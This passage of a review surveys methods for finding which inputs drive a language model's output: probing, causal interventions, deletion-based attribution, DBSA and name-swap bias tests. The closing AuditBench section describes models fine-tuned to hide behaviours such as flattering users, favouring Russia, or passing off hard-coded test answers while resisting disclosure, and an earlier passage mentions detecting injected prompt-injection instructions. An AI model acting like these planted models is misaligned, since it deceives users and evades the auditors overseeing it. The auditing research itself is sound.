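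| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is present but not used. Probes found them far more often than guessing would, yet deleting information about them from BERT didn't reduce its accuracy. Deleting information about which of 12 parts of speech a word belonged to did reduce accuracy. When the word was masked, accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns.

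Elazar and colleagues also conclude that BERT uses grammatical relations, but the evidence for this is weak. They deleted 738 of the 768 directions to get that result, and deleting random directions did almost as much damage. BERT's accuracy at predicting masked words was 4.67% after either deletion.

Probe accuracy didn't predict how much deleting a property hurt BERT's performance. The rank correlation across the six properties was about 0.09 (p = 0.871). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with six properties only a correlation of almost 0.9 would have been statistically significant. The calculation also includes damage that random deletion would cause. Subtracting that damage gives a correlation of about 0.58 for the figures in the table, but only about 0.26 for the masked version. So probe accuracy might be loosely related to how much BERT uses a property. The phrase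 boundaries are better evidence that a property can be easy to detect without affecting the output.

Even that result applies only to the final layer. When Elazar and colleagues deleted information about phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers and masked the words, predictions got worse. BERT may use this information early on and retain it afterwards without using it.

### Damage to other properties

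An intervention can also change the output by damaging something other than its target. Suppose the men in a probe's training prompts tended to have weaker cases than the women. The first entry of the activation would then help predict sex, and training might give the probe a tilted direction such as (0.6, 0.8). Deleting that direction turns (3, 1) into (1.44, −1.08), and the score for "No" falls from 6 to 2.88. The score falls because the deletion removed information about the case, but a researcher would conclude that the model uses the defendant's sex.

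Elazar and colleagues checked for this by giving the deleted property back as an extra input and retraining the word-prediction step. Accuracy recovered fully for most properties, but only to 74% for grammatical relations. Recovery doesn't prove that the deletion was precise, because retraining may have compensated for other damage.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured the problem. They cite earlier work by Kumar, Tan and Sharma suggesting that most of an intervention's effect may come from damage to correlated properties. Their own experiments used sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door", in which BERT had to choose between "lock" and "locks". The intervention targeted the number of the subject, "boy", and was supposed to leave the number of "keys" alone. A second set of probes, trained on separate sentences, checked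 the result in two ways:

- **Completeness** is how fully the intervention changed or removed the target property.
- **Selectivity** is how little it changed the other property. This is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's use of the word.

Both range from 0 to 1. Reliability is their harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. The table gives results for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting.

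| Method | Intervention | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | switches the number, linear | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | switches the number, nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | removes the number, linear | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | removes the number, linear | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

A completeness of 0.33 means that after INLP, the checking probes still gave either singular or plural a probability of about 0.83 on average, instead of the 0.50 expected if the information were gone. Canby and colleagues think removal works badly because no real sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so the result is unlike any activation the checking probes were trained on. Switching singular to plural is at least meant to produce an activation that could come from a real sentence.

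Canby and colleagues reply to the critics that the worst problems affect removal, not causal probing in general. The AlterRep results support this. BERT normally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, but at most settings AlterRep made it choose the wrong one almost every time. This is good evidence that BERT uses the subject's number in its final layer. Still, AlterRep's selectivity of 0.72 means it also disturbed information about "keys". Nonlinear methods disturbed it more, which fits a warning in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) that more powerful interventions may cause more collateral damage.

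These results weaken both positive and negative findings from amnesic probing. If INLP leaves some of a property behind, the model may keep using it, so finding no effect doesn't prove that the property is unused. If INLP also removes other information, that loss could cause an effect even when the model doesn't use the property. However, Canby and colleagues judge the interventions with additional probes, which can also make errors.

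Their experiments also suggest that the second error matters in practice. In BERT's first nine layers, nonlinear interventions were more reliable than AlterRep, and nonlinear checking probes were more accurate than linear ones in every layer. The early and middle layers may therefore encode number partly in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Interventions without a probe

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, object that a probe's boundary between singular and plural may not match the one the model uses. Their method needs no probe for the intervention. To make a model treat "key" as plural, it moves the activation in the direction that most increases the score of "are" relative to "is". In the last layer this direction is

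> d = w_are − w_is

where each w is the row of output weights for that word. They report higher reliability than earlier methods on two collections of grammatical tests, with Llama 3 8B and the much smaller Pythia-70M.

This is an effective way to control the output, but a change in the output is no longer evidence that the model uses grammatical number. Moving the last activation by 0.5d raises "are" relative to "is" by 0.5‖d‖² in any sentence. The same formula, with d computed for "banana" instead of "are", would raise "banana" relative to "is". Evidence about number requires other checks, such as whether the intervention changes a probe's prediction of the subject's number and leaves unrelated properties unchanged.

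### Grammaticality in 25 models

Researchers have since applied probes to much larger models. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, studied 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, including Llama, Qwen and OLMo models. They used a simple linear probe whose direction is the difference between the average activations for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

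They trained the probe on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, and tested it on 67 sets of sentence pairs such as "These dogs like to jump" and "These dogs likes to jump". They counted a probe as successful on a set if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, and by at least 5 percentage points. The share of sets on which the probe succeeded ranged from 13.4% for the smallest model, Pythia-14M, to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

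When Li and Kim trained the probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model, so the probes weren't merely detecting how probable a sentence was.

Li and Kim also compared the probe with the model's output on how often each ranked the grammatical sentence of a pair higher. The probe did up to 13.4 points worse than the output probabilities in small models, and up to 6.9 points better in larger ones. The small models' outputs distinguished sentences that the probe could not, so the probe's failure did not show that the model lacked the information. For the larger models, Li and Kim suggest that some grammatical information doesn't reach the output.

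That second conclusion needs more evidence. The probability of a sentence combines the predictions for all its words and also reflects how common and plausible those words are. The probe uses one vector, at the final punctuation mark, and its training isolates grammaticality. The probe could therefore do better than sentence probability even if the model uses all the grammatical information it has. Li and Kim didn't alter the activations to test whether it does.

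Another of their experiments bears more directly on individual input tokens. In 40 of the sets, annotations mark the word at which a sentence becomes ungrammatical, such as "likes" after "These dogs". Probes could not distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences just before that word, but often could once the model had processed it. The information must therefore have arrived with "likes", although it also depends on "dogs", since "likes" is correct after "This dog". The experiment shows when the model registers the error, but not whether the error changes what the model writes next.

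### Which words drive a relation probe

Popovič and Färber checked whether their relation probes depended on telltale words. They took 16 relations, such as one thing crossing another, and used five example texts per relation to calculate how characteristic each word was of that relation. They then compared these values with the TokenScores in new texts.

The average rank correlation was only 0.095 to 0.115 across the four models. Only 5.3% to 7.7% of the probes' errors met the study's criteria for strong alignment with typical words.

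Although the correlation was weak, between 47% and 49% of the positive TokenScore fell on words characteristic of the predicted relation. A correlation over a whole text also includes many words that barely matter to either measure, and five examples give only a rough idea of which words are typical. In one text about a bridge, the probe gave high scores both to "crosses", which states the relation, and to "bridge", which only tends to appear with it.

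TokenScore explains only the probe's decision, so none of this shows which words the language model depends on. If "crosses" had a low TokenScore, the model might still need the word to name the river. A probe's failure also doesn't show that the model lacks the information. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's F1 score was 99% for the relation between a star and its constellation but only 40% for "part of". Popovič and Färber suggest that the model may store several relations between the same two things in overlapping directions, which would make them hard for a linear probe to distinguish even if the model could still retrieve the right answer.

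### What a probe adds, and when a null result is informative

Attention and gradient scores can rank "Jamal" above "shoplifting", but they can't show what information the model has extracted from the name, which might be the defendant's sex, his likely ethnicity, or only that "he" refers to him. Probes can test for each of these separately and show at which layer and position the information becomes available. An auditor who finds information about sex at the last position has a reason to test whether changing "he" to "she" and replacing the name affects the advice.

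Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative probing result can be more meaningful than a positive one, since a model can't use information it doesn't have. But one probe's failure to find the information doesn't show that it is absent. The evidence is stronger if nonlinear probes fail too, and if the same probes succeed on activations known to contain the information.

The strength of a null result also depends on the layer and position tested. A standard transformer calculates its next-token distribution from the final-layer vector at the last position, so information missing from that vector can't affect the next token directly. A null result at an earlier layer or another position is much weaker evidence, because the information could reach the output by a different route.

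Even a perfect probe at the right location can give a misleading null result. Suppose the final activation is a single number, 1 for men accused of shoplifting and women accused of fraud, and −1 for women accused of shoplifting and men accused of fraud. If all four cases are equally common, the number is 1 for half the men and half the women, so no probe can predict sex from it better than chance. But changing the defendant's sex while keeping the charge the same always changes the number, which changes the advice.

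Training a separate probe for each offence would reveal this. More generally, the prompts should differ only in the property under study. If the final vector is the same when "Jamal" is replaced with "Connor" in an otherwise identical prompt, the model must produce the same next-token probabilities for both prompts. Researchers need to compare the outputs only if the vectors differ, to see whether the difference changes those probabilities.

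## Behavioural sensitivity tests: procedure, findings and failures

Behavioural sensitivity tests change the prompt and compare the outputs. A tester can replace a word, delete one or more words, or vary the names or layout in a template. A tester can also delete many random subsets of words and estimate each word's effect from the results. A test that finds no difference may have been too small to detect one, so the model may still depend on the altered words.

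Standard deletion tests need the probability a model assigns to a given answer. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) notes that models available only through an API typically don't report this probability, so its experiments used open models such as GPT-2, OPT and Mistral. Without probabilities, a tester has to generate answers and compare their texts, which takes more runs and adds sampling noise.

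### Deleting random subsets

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, delete random subsets of a text to find out which parts of it led to an answer. Their method usually treats each sentence as one unit:

1. Make at least 32 versions of the text, deleting each sentence from each version with probability one half.
2. Run the model on every version and record the probability p of the original answer.
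3. Convert p to log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences present. Each sentence's weight is its score.

> predicted log-odds = b + Σ_j w_j v_j

Here v_j is 1 if a version contains sentence j and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose that in a long legal prompt, the sentence that mentions shoplifting has a weight of 3. Adding that sentence to a version in which p is 0.12 would raise p to 0.73.

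In one example, 32 versions of a 98-sentence text were enough. Ordinary regression can't estimate 98 weights from 32 results. ContextCite uses lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero, which works because an answer often depends on only a few sentences. In theory, the number of versions needed rises in proportion to the number of sentences that matter, but only with the logarithm of the total. If the same number of sentences mattered, a text with 980 sentences would need about 1.5 times as many versions as one with 98.

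Single words are harder to score than sentences because an answer can depend on many words at once, and words interact more strongly than sentences do. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored words, ContextCite predicted the effects of deletions less accurately than it did for sentences, but it still matched or beat the methods they compared it with.

Deleting a sentence can also change what the remaining text means. In "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco", "He" refers to Charlie, but it refers to John once the middle sentence is deleted. If the model's answer changes, the cause may be this new reading rather than the lost information about where Charlie lives.

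ContextCite needs probabilities, but TokenSHAP works with text alone. Horovicz and Goldshmidt (2024), in *TokenSHAP*, delete each word once, then delete random subsets, and generate an answer for every altered prompt. They measure how similar each answer is to the original by comparing the words the two contain, with rarer words counting for more:

> score of word i = average similarity with i present − average similarity with i deleted

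If the average similarity is 0.8 with "shoplifting" present and 0.3 without it, the word scores 0.5. One weakness is that the method compares words instead of meanings, so it rates "He should plead guilty" and "He should not plead guilty" as very similar.

Averaged over all subsets, this difference is what game theorists call the Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value that the method's name suggests. The Shapley value gives subsets of different sizes different weights. If any one of three words is enough to produce an answer, each word has a Banzhaf value of 1/4 and a Shapley value of 1/3. The published pseudocode also mistakenly limits the number of altered prompts to the number of words. Deleting each word on its own uses up that limit, so the pseudocode never deletes a larger subset.

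The slip is probably only in the pseudocode, because Horovicz and Goldshmidt did vary the share of subsets they sampled. In their results, adding random subsets to the single deletions improved accuracy only when the sample included at least 40% of all possible subsets. For a 20-word prompt, the model would have to generate about 419,000 answers. With any realistic number of runs on a long prompt, TokenSHAP may be little more accurate than deleting words one at a time.

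Horovicz and Goldshmidt also inserted random words into prompts and checked whether these scored lower than the original words. The average gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when they asked a language model to rate the words, and 0.017 for random scores. Random scores should show no gap on average, so 0.017 suggests that the test is noisy. TokenSHAP's gap is only about twice as large. The test also assumes that the inserted words have no effect, and it doesn't show whether TokenSHAP finds every original word that matters.

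A stronger test of ContextCite uses prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model will read. Cohen-Wang and colleagues inserted such instructions into texts, and ContextCite gave the injected text the highest score more than 95% of the time. However, a successful injection largely determines the answer, so it is easier to find than a name that changes the answer slightly.

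### Redundant evidence and grouped deletion

Because "Jamal" and "he" are redundant clues to the defendant's sex, a tester may need to delete both to see an effect. The same problem arises in longer texts, where a fact can appear in several places. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) measured the effect of this repetition in long documents that models read as images. Masking every copy of a fact changed the answer much more often than masking only the copy that annotators had marked as the source. The lower bound of every estimate of the gap was above 22 percentage points. Masking random lines covering the same area changed between 3.7% and 10.1% of answers, so damage to the page explains only a small part of the effect.

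Redundancy can also make single deletion look better than it is, because some test sets leave out many of the questions on which single deletion fails. The procedure for building these sets masks each part of a page in turn and discards questions for which no single part clearly matters. *One Fact, Many Places* applied this filter to 145 questions and kept 68% of those whose answer appeared once on the page, but only 37% of the 30 whose answer appeared more than once. The second figure is imprecise because that group is so small.

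Removing random subsets of the text helps when a fact is repeated, because some removals delete every copy. If a fact appears twice, about a quarter of ContextCite's versions contain neither copy. If it appears six times, only about one version in 64 lacks all six. With 32 versions, there is then a 60% chance that every version keeps at least one copy, and the answer may never change. With 128 versions, that chance falls to 13%.

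Cohen-Wang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest testing the linear model on versions it wasn't fitted to. That is sensible, but the model can pass this test despite the weakness if none of the extra versions removes all six copies. In *One Fact, Many Places*, ContextCite's rankings were only moderately stable between 64 and 128 versions.

A tester could look for every redundant pair by deleting each pair of words in turn, but the number of groups grows quickly with group size. A 60-word prompt has 60 single words, 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. If the tester needs 40 answers for each deletion, the pairs alone require 70,800 answers.

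*AttriBoT* (2024) reduces the computation needed for single deletions by scoring large passages first and then only the sentences inside the most important ones. It can also use a smaller model to discard passages that seem unimportant. But if the same fact appears in two passages, deleting only one may have little effect, so the search may never reach the sentences that contain it. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how many model calls are needed to approximate all the single-deletion scores at once, but even perfect estimates of those scores would miss redundant evidence.

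When the tester already suspects that the model depends on a particular fact, it is safer to start by removing every word that could reveal it. For the legal prompt, this means removing every word that could reveal the defendant's sex, confirming that the advice changes, and then restoring the words one at a time. If restoring either "Jamal" or "he" brings back the original advice, each word is enough on its own. This takes only a few more comparisons than deleting the words one at a time, but it won't detect two words whose effects cancel, such as the double "not", which only single deletions reveal.

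The prompt can also repeat information that the model learned in training. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether deletion can show if a model's claim came from a document or from training. Across six models, deleting one passage at a time gave AUROCs of 0.541 to 0.667 (guessing gives 0.5), and deleting the whole context gave 0.619 to 0.751. ContextCite scored 0.507 on Qwen2.5-7B, with an interval of 0.413 to 0.605, so it may have done no better than guessing.

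If a document gives 1997 as the launch year of a spacecraft and the model also learned that year in training, deleting the year from the document may not change the model's answer. Replacing 1997 with 1996 would show more directly whether the answer depends on the document.

### Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis step by step

Deletion is a drastic change, and it often produces broken sentences. Rauba and colleagues instead replace each word with near-synonyms and test whether the answers change. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis (DBSA), needs a model's text answers but not its probabilities. It builds on *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), which compares a model's answers before and after any change to the prompt. DBSA applies this comparison to every word:

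1. Ask a language model for near-synonyms of each word. Rauba and colleagues used GPT-4, and their published examples list three per word.
2. Replace one word with one synonym, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.
3. Generate 40 answers to the original prompt and 40 to the altered prompt.
4. Convert each answer into an embedding, so that answers with similar meanings have similar vectors.
5. Calculate the energy distance between the two sets of vectors.
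6. Run a permutation test to estimate how easily chance could have produced that distance.
7. Average the distances and the p-values over the synonyms. If the word occurs more than once, average over its positions too.

The energy distance in the code is

> E = 2 × average distance between the sets − average distance within the original set − average distance within the altered set

The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. If the distance averages 0.30 between the sets, 0.10 within the original set and 0.12 within the altered set, then E is 2 × 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.12 = 0.38. Subtracting the distances within each set corrects for the ordinary variation between answers to the same prompt.

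The formula in the paper's main text uses similarities instead of distances, which reverses the sign. With similarities of 0.70, 0.90 and 0.88, it gives −0.38. An implementation of this formula would give the lowest scores to the words that change the answers most, and the permutation test would give those words p-values close to 1.

The permutation test pools all 80 answers, then shuffles them, splits them into two new sets of 40 and recalculates E 500 times. If the synonym has no effect, the original split is like any other random split, so its E should not be unusually large. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce an E at least as large as the original. If 10 of the 500 do, p is 0.02. Shuffling takes little compute because it reuses the same answers.

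Generating the answers is expensive. A prompt of 60 different words, with 3 synonyms per word and 40 answers per synonym, needs

> 60 × 3 × 40 = 7,200 answers

plus 40 for the original prompt, provided that the tester reuses those 40 in every comparison. This is manageable for a short prompt that many people will use, but not for checking every answer a chatbot gives.

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) avoid these repeated runs by training a separate network on a model's prompts and answers. The network then identifies influential prompt sentences without querying the model again. They describe the result as observational attribution, not causal modelling. For example, the network could learn that advice about pleas usually follows a mention of an offence, but that wouldn't show that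 a particular answer would have changed if the offence had been different.

### What DBSA measures

Rauba and colleagues define sensitivity much like a gradient, as the change in the output divided by the size of a vanishingly small change in the input. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, so DBSA replaces them with near-synonyms. But it doesn't divide by the distance between a word and its replacement, so a word may score highly just because its synonyms are poor matches.

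Some synonyms in the published lists change the meaning of the prompt. For a prompt about insider trading, the replacements for "insider" are "internal", "in-house" and "privileged". "In-house trading" is not a crime, so a good legal adviser should give a different answer. Close synonyms, such as "culpable" for "guilty", can hide dependence that an antonym would reveal. DBSA can use any replacement, and an auditor interested in names or antonyms should choose the replacements by hand.

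DBSA also changes one position at a time. If the legal prompt mentioned Jamal twice, replacing only one mention would leave a prompt about two people, so an auditor would have to replace both to test the effect of the name.

The choice of cosine distance creates a less obvious gap. If every answer's vector has length 1, E simplifies to

> E = ‖average vector of the original answers − average vector of the altered answers‖²

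DBSA then detects only a change in the average. Suppose three-quarters of the original answers have the vector (1, 0) and the rest have (−1, 0). After the change, half have (0.5, 0.87) and half have (0.5, −0.87). Both averages are (0.5, 0), so E is 0, even though no new answer matches an old one. Straight-line distance would detect the difference. Rauba and colleagues found that the two distances gave similar word rankings in their experiments, so such cases may be rare. But an auditor would want to know if a word made advice more erratic without changing its average.

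### Low power, averaged p-values and many tests

Rauba and colleagues applied DBSA to a description of a patient with heart failure to illustrate how it could support doctors. None of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, and the researchers concluded that the model was stable. A test with too little statistical power would likely also find no significant effects.

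Suppose a model recommends a treatment in 50% of its answers, and changing one word in the prompt raises this to 65%. With 40 answers to each prompt, a standard test at the 5% level that records only whether each answer recommends the treatment would detect the difference a little over a quarter of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 170 answers to each prompt. DBSA compares whole answers, so its power will differ, but a test with 40 answers per prompt can easily miss a change that matters to patients. An interval for the size of the effect would be more informative here than a p-value because it would show which effects the test can rule out.

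DBSA's averaged p-values make significant results even rarer. If three synonyms give p-values of 0.001, 0.60 and 0.80, the average is 0.467, which hides strong evidence that one synonym changes the answers. The average also isn't a valid p-value. When nothing has an effect, a valid p-value falls below 0.05 about 5% of the time, but the average of three independent p-values does so only 0.06% of the time. DBSA's tests aren't independent, because they share the original answers, but averaging can still make the test far stricter than it looks. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025), which uses the same kind of permutation test, gives each change its own p-value.

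Reporting separate p-values creates a different problem, because a long prompt requires many tests. With 180 synonyms and a threshold of 0.05, about nine will look significant by chance even if none of them affects the model's answers. The simplest correction divides the threshold by 180, giving 0.00028. With 500 shuffles, the smallest p-value above zero is 0.002, so an auditor would need at least 3,600 shuffles for this correction. The extra shuffles take little compute, but the stricter threshold also lowers the tests' power, which only more answers can restore.

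The highlighting can also mislead readers. DBSA shades words by their relative scores, so some word will be the darkest even if none matters. In the clinical example, Rauba and colleagues took the five highlighted words as further support because they seemed appropriate. In a contract example, they took the high scores of "agreement", "California" and "AI software" as confirmation that the model was attending to the right terms, but both examples show only that the highlights are plausible.

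Rauba and colleagues also ranked the words of the clinical prompt for seven models and compared the rankings. The correlation between the GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 rankings was only 0.14, although they describe the two models as relatively well aligned. Ten of the other 20 pairs had higher correlations, including 0.44 between Mistral 7B and a small model that writes prompts for image generators.

The low correlations could mean that the models depend on different words, or that the rankings are mostly noise. Running DBSA twice on the same model would help to tell which. If two runs on GPT-4 correlated at 0.9, the correlation of 0.14 between models would show a real difference, but if they correlated at only 0.2, it would show very little. The correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 became more stable as the number of answers increased, which shows that sample size matters but not how closely two runs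 on the same model would agree.

Exact probabilities would remove the sampling noise, but not quite all variation. Shilpika and colleagues note that a model's log-probabilities can vary slightly between runs on the same graphics processor, because rounding errors depend on the order of the calculations. Before interpreting very small differences, a tester should run the unchanged prompt several times.

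### Prompt formats and roles

Behavioural tests have been most useful for questions chosen in advance, such as whether the layout of a prompt affects the answers. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues varied separators, spacing and capital letters without changing what the prompts meant. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were still sensitive to format.

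Hua and colleagues argued in 2025 that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts came from the way researchers scored the answers. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. Performance varied much less when another language model judged whether each answer was correct than when the scoring required particular wording. A new format can therefore change the wording of a model's answer without changing its meaning. A change in wording or meaning is a form of dependence in the broad sense, but a user who only wants the right answer will care much less about the wording.

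Changes in a prompt's format can still affect the content of the answer. Shilpika and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 1B a short text labelled "Passage", followed by a question about when the Cassini space probe was launched. The model gave a muddled answer that included the correct year, 1997. The token "age" in "Passage" had a negative score, meaning that the answer would have been more likely with other tokens in its place. When they changed the label to "Sentence", the answer became more coherent. This is one prompt and a very small model, but it shows how a token-level score can suggest a change that a tester can check by generating a new answer.

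Testers can also change the role a prompt gives the model, for example by asking it to answer as a doctor. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* reports that large models' answers were stable across medical roles, while small models' answers varied. As with the clinical prompt, stability is convincing only if the test could have detected a difference large enough to matter.

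### Name swaps

A name-swap test uses a template with a gap for the name and keeps everything else the same. The simplest measure of its effect is

> effect = share of favourable answers with names from group A − share with names from group B

Testers should use several names per group. "Jamal" and "Connor" may also suggest different ages or social classes, so a difference in the model's output between the two names isn't necessarily due to the groups they represent. Testers also need several templates, since a result from one template may hold only for that kind of prompt.

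Karvonen and Marks showed in 2025 that the rest of the prompt can change the result of a sensitivity test. They asked language models to assess job applicants whose apparent race and gender varied. Earlier studies had suggested that a simple instruction to avoid bias could remove differences between groups. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to be highly selective, interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups. The differences consistently favoured Black over white applicants and women over men.

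Averaging over many applications makes effects of this size easier to detect. Suppose a model recommends an interview for 50% of one group and 62% of the other. A test would usually miss this gap with 40 answers per group and find it with several hundred. However, if a name helps applicants for half of the jobs and hurts them equally for the rest, the average effect is zero even though the name affects every decision. An auditor should therefore also look at the results for each job.

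A change in output after a name swap is good evidence that the name has an effect, but not of what the model infers from it. More swaps can help show what it infers, such as comparing men's and women's names that suggest the same ethnicity. Swaps alone can't show where in the network the name has its effect.

### Internal scores on the same inputs

Rauba and colleagues claim that DBSA can reveal sensitivities that existing interpretability methods may overlook. They don't test this, and they leave comparison with methods that use the model's internals to future work. Other researchers have applied attention, gradients and deletion tests to the same inputs, though not to test DBSA.

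Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared ContextCite with average attention and the gradient norm on questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require information from several documents, and news summaries. They deleted the sentences each method scored highest and measured how much less likely the original answer became. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of deleting random sets of sentences. With 32 versions of the context, ContextCite matched or beat both other methods in every test. Attention came close on Llama 3 8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a good result for attention on one model is weak evidence that it will work on another.

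In their later paper on AT2, Cohen-Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with individual tokens as well as sentences, using 400 examples from each of several datasets. Average attention again did badly on a Phi model, Phi-3.5-mini. In the question about the football game, it gave its highest score to an apparently arbitrary token, while a deletion-based method with 256 versions highlighted tokens related to the answer. AT2 consistently beat both average attention and the gradient norm. Attention weights can therefore be informative even when their plain average is a poor guide.

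Shilpika and colleagues compared their replacement score with gradient and deletion methods on six small models and seven prompts. Their score did better than the other methods, or almost as well, in most cases. However, the sample is small, and the tests measured how the probability of a fixed answer changed when the prompt was altered, which is close to what their score calculates.

The same concern applies more strongly to the comparisons with ContextCite, which used deletions to score sentences and was then tested by deletion. This gave it an advantage, but doesn't make the comparison unfair for someone who wants to know what would happen if a passage were missing. None of these experiments tested whether attention, gradients or deletion scores would identify a name whose replacement changes the answer.

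## Audits that compare behavioural and internal tools

A planted-cue test shows whether a method gives a high score to a token that the tester already knows about. An auditor often has no such token in mind. If nobody suspects that a legal chatbot responds to names, "Jamal" could rank third in a list of attribution scores and go unnoticed. Some researchers have therefore hidden a cue or a behaviour in a model and left investigators to find it.

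### Unknown cues in image classifiers

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of this problem. It used image classifiers, so it is only indirect evidence about language models. The researchers trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, after adding a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the cue, they added it to images from other classes and required the prediction to switch to the cue's class more than 85% of the time. They also trained normal models, which switched less than 10% of the time.

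The study then compared heat maps from four gradient-based methods with an ideal map that highlights only the cue, using a similarity measure on which identical maps score 1. For the hospital tag on hand X-rays, the plain gradient's maps scored 0.65 when the model used the tag and 0.56 when it did not. On dog photographs the scores were 0.71 and 0.76, so the maps matched the tag slightly better when the model ignored it. A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the model used it.

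An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may also look only at images without one, where no heat map can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether the maps for such images gave any other warning, and concluded that they didn't. Their figures are less clear, because for three of the four methods, maps from the two kinds of model had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42. But an engineer with a single model has no normal model to compare it with.

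In one study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). When the classifier relied on a cue that nobody had mentioned to them, the median rating was 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the model. Among people who knew about possible cues, only those using a method called TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction responds to a concept that the user names, so it can't help users who don't know which concept to test. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may detect unknown cues.

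### AuditBench

In *AuditBench* (February 2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues set a similar task for language models, with an AI agent as the investigator. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or presenting hard-coded answers to programming tests as complete solutions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations and through documents describing it. For each behaviour and training method, they made two models, one more resistant than the other to disclosing its behaviour, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

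The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and set its system prompt in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it had an additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any described the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model in each configuration.

| Addition to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
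|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | starts the model's reply, has it write the user's message, or has it continue plain text | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | provides records of earlier automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Assisted prefilling | a second model writes up to 100 varied prompts and reply openings | 51.6% |
| Assisted user sampling | a second model writes up to 100 varied conversations for the model to continue as the user | 53.2% |
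| Assisted text completion | a second model writes up to 100 varied texts to continue | 58.0% |

The other five configurations used internal tools. On models less resistant to disclosure, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% after document training and changed it by about one percentage point after conversation training. On the more resistant models, they lowered it by 3.5 points after document training and 3.8 after conversation training. Anthropic wrote in a summary of the work that internal tools help "primarily on easier targets".

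Assisted prompting also worked much better on some models than others. Assisted text completion succeeded in more than 80% of runs on document-trained models, but on the more resistant conversation-trained models no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

Tools that produced accurate evidence often failed to help the agent, which Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never used it. Steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to faults it didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Its success rate with this tool was only 22.3%. In another case, an internal tool reported features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which pointed towards the hard-coded answers, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead. A stronger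 agent might have used the same evidence better, so the success rates depend on both the tool and the agent.

One hidden behaviour, in which the model gives only positive feedback to users who say they are researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally, closely resembles dependence on a token. No internal tool helped the agent find this behaviour. With assisted user sampling, the agent found it in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another, because the models wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated users from different companies. Three of the internal tools read activations only from a fixed set of 50 general prompts. If none of those prompts mentioned the user's employer, these tools had no activations from inputs that would trigger the behaviour.

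Sheshadri and colleagues obtained these success rates by repeating their experiments. A data error had caused some of the original models to invent the user's next message, so they first corrected the data and retrained the affected models. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a 59% success rate for a tool that trains models to describe their own learned behaviours, compared with 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best internal tool. The 53% and 44% figures appear to predate the correction, so the 59% doesn't show that the new tool outperforms assisted text completion, which has a revised rate of 58.0%.

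Sheshadri and colleagues also released smaller versions of the models, based on Qwen3-14B. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of them and found that only 7 clearly showed the intended behaviour, so anyone who audits a Qwen model should first check that it does. The success rates above are for the Llama models, which all showed their intended behaviour more strongly than the original Llama.

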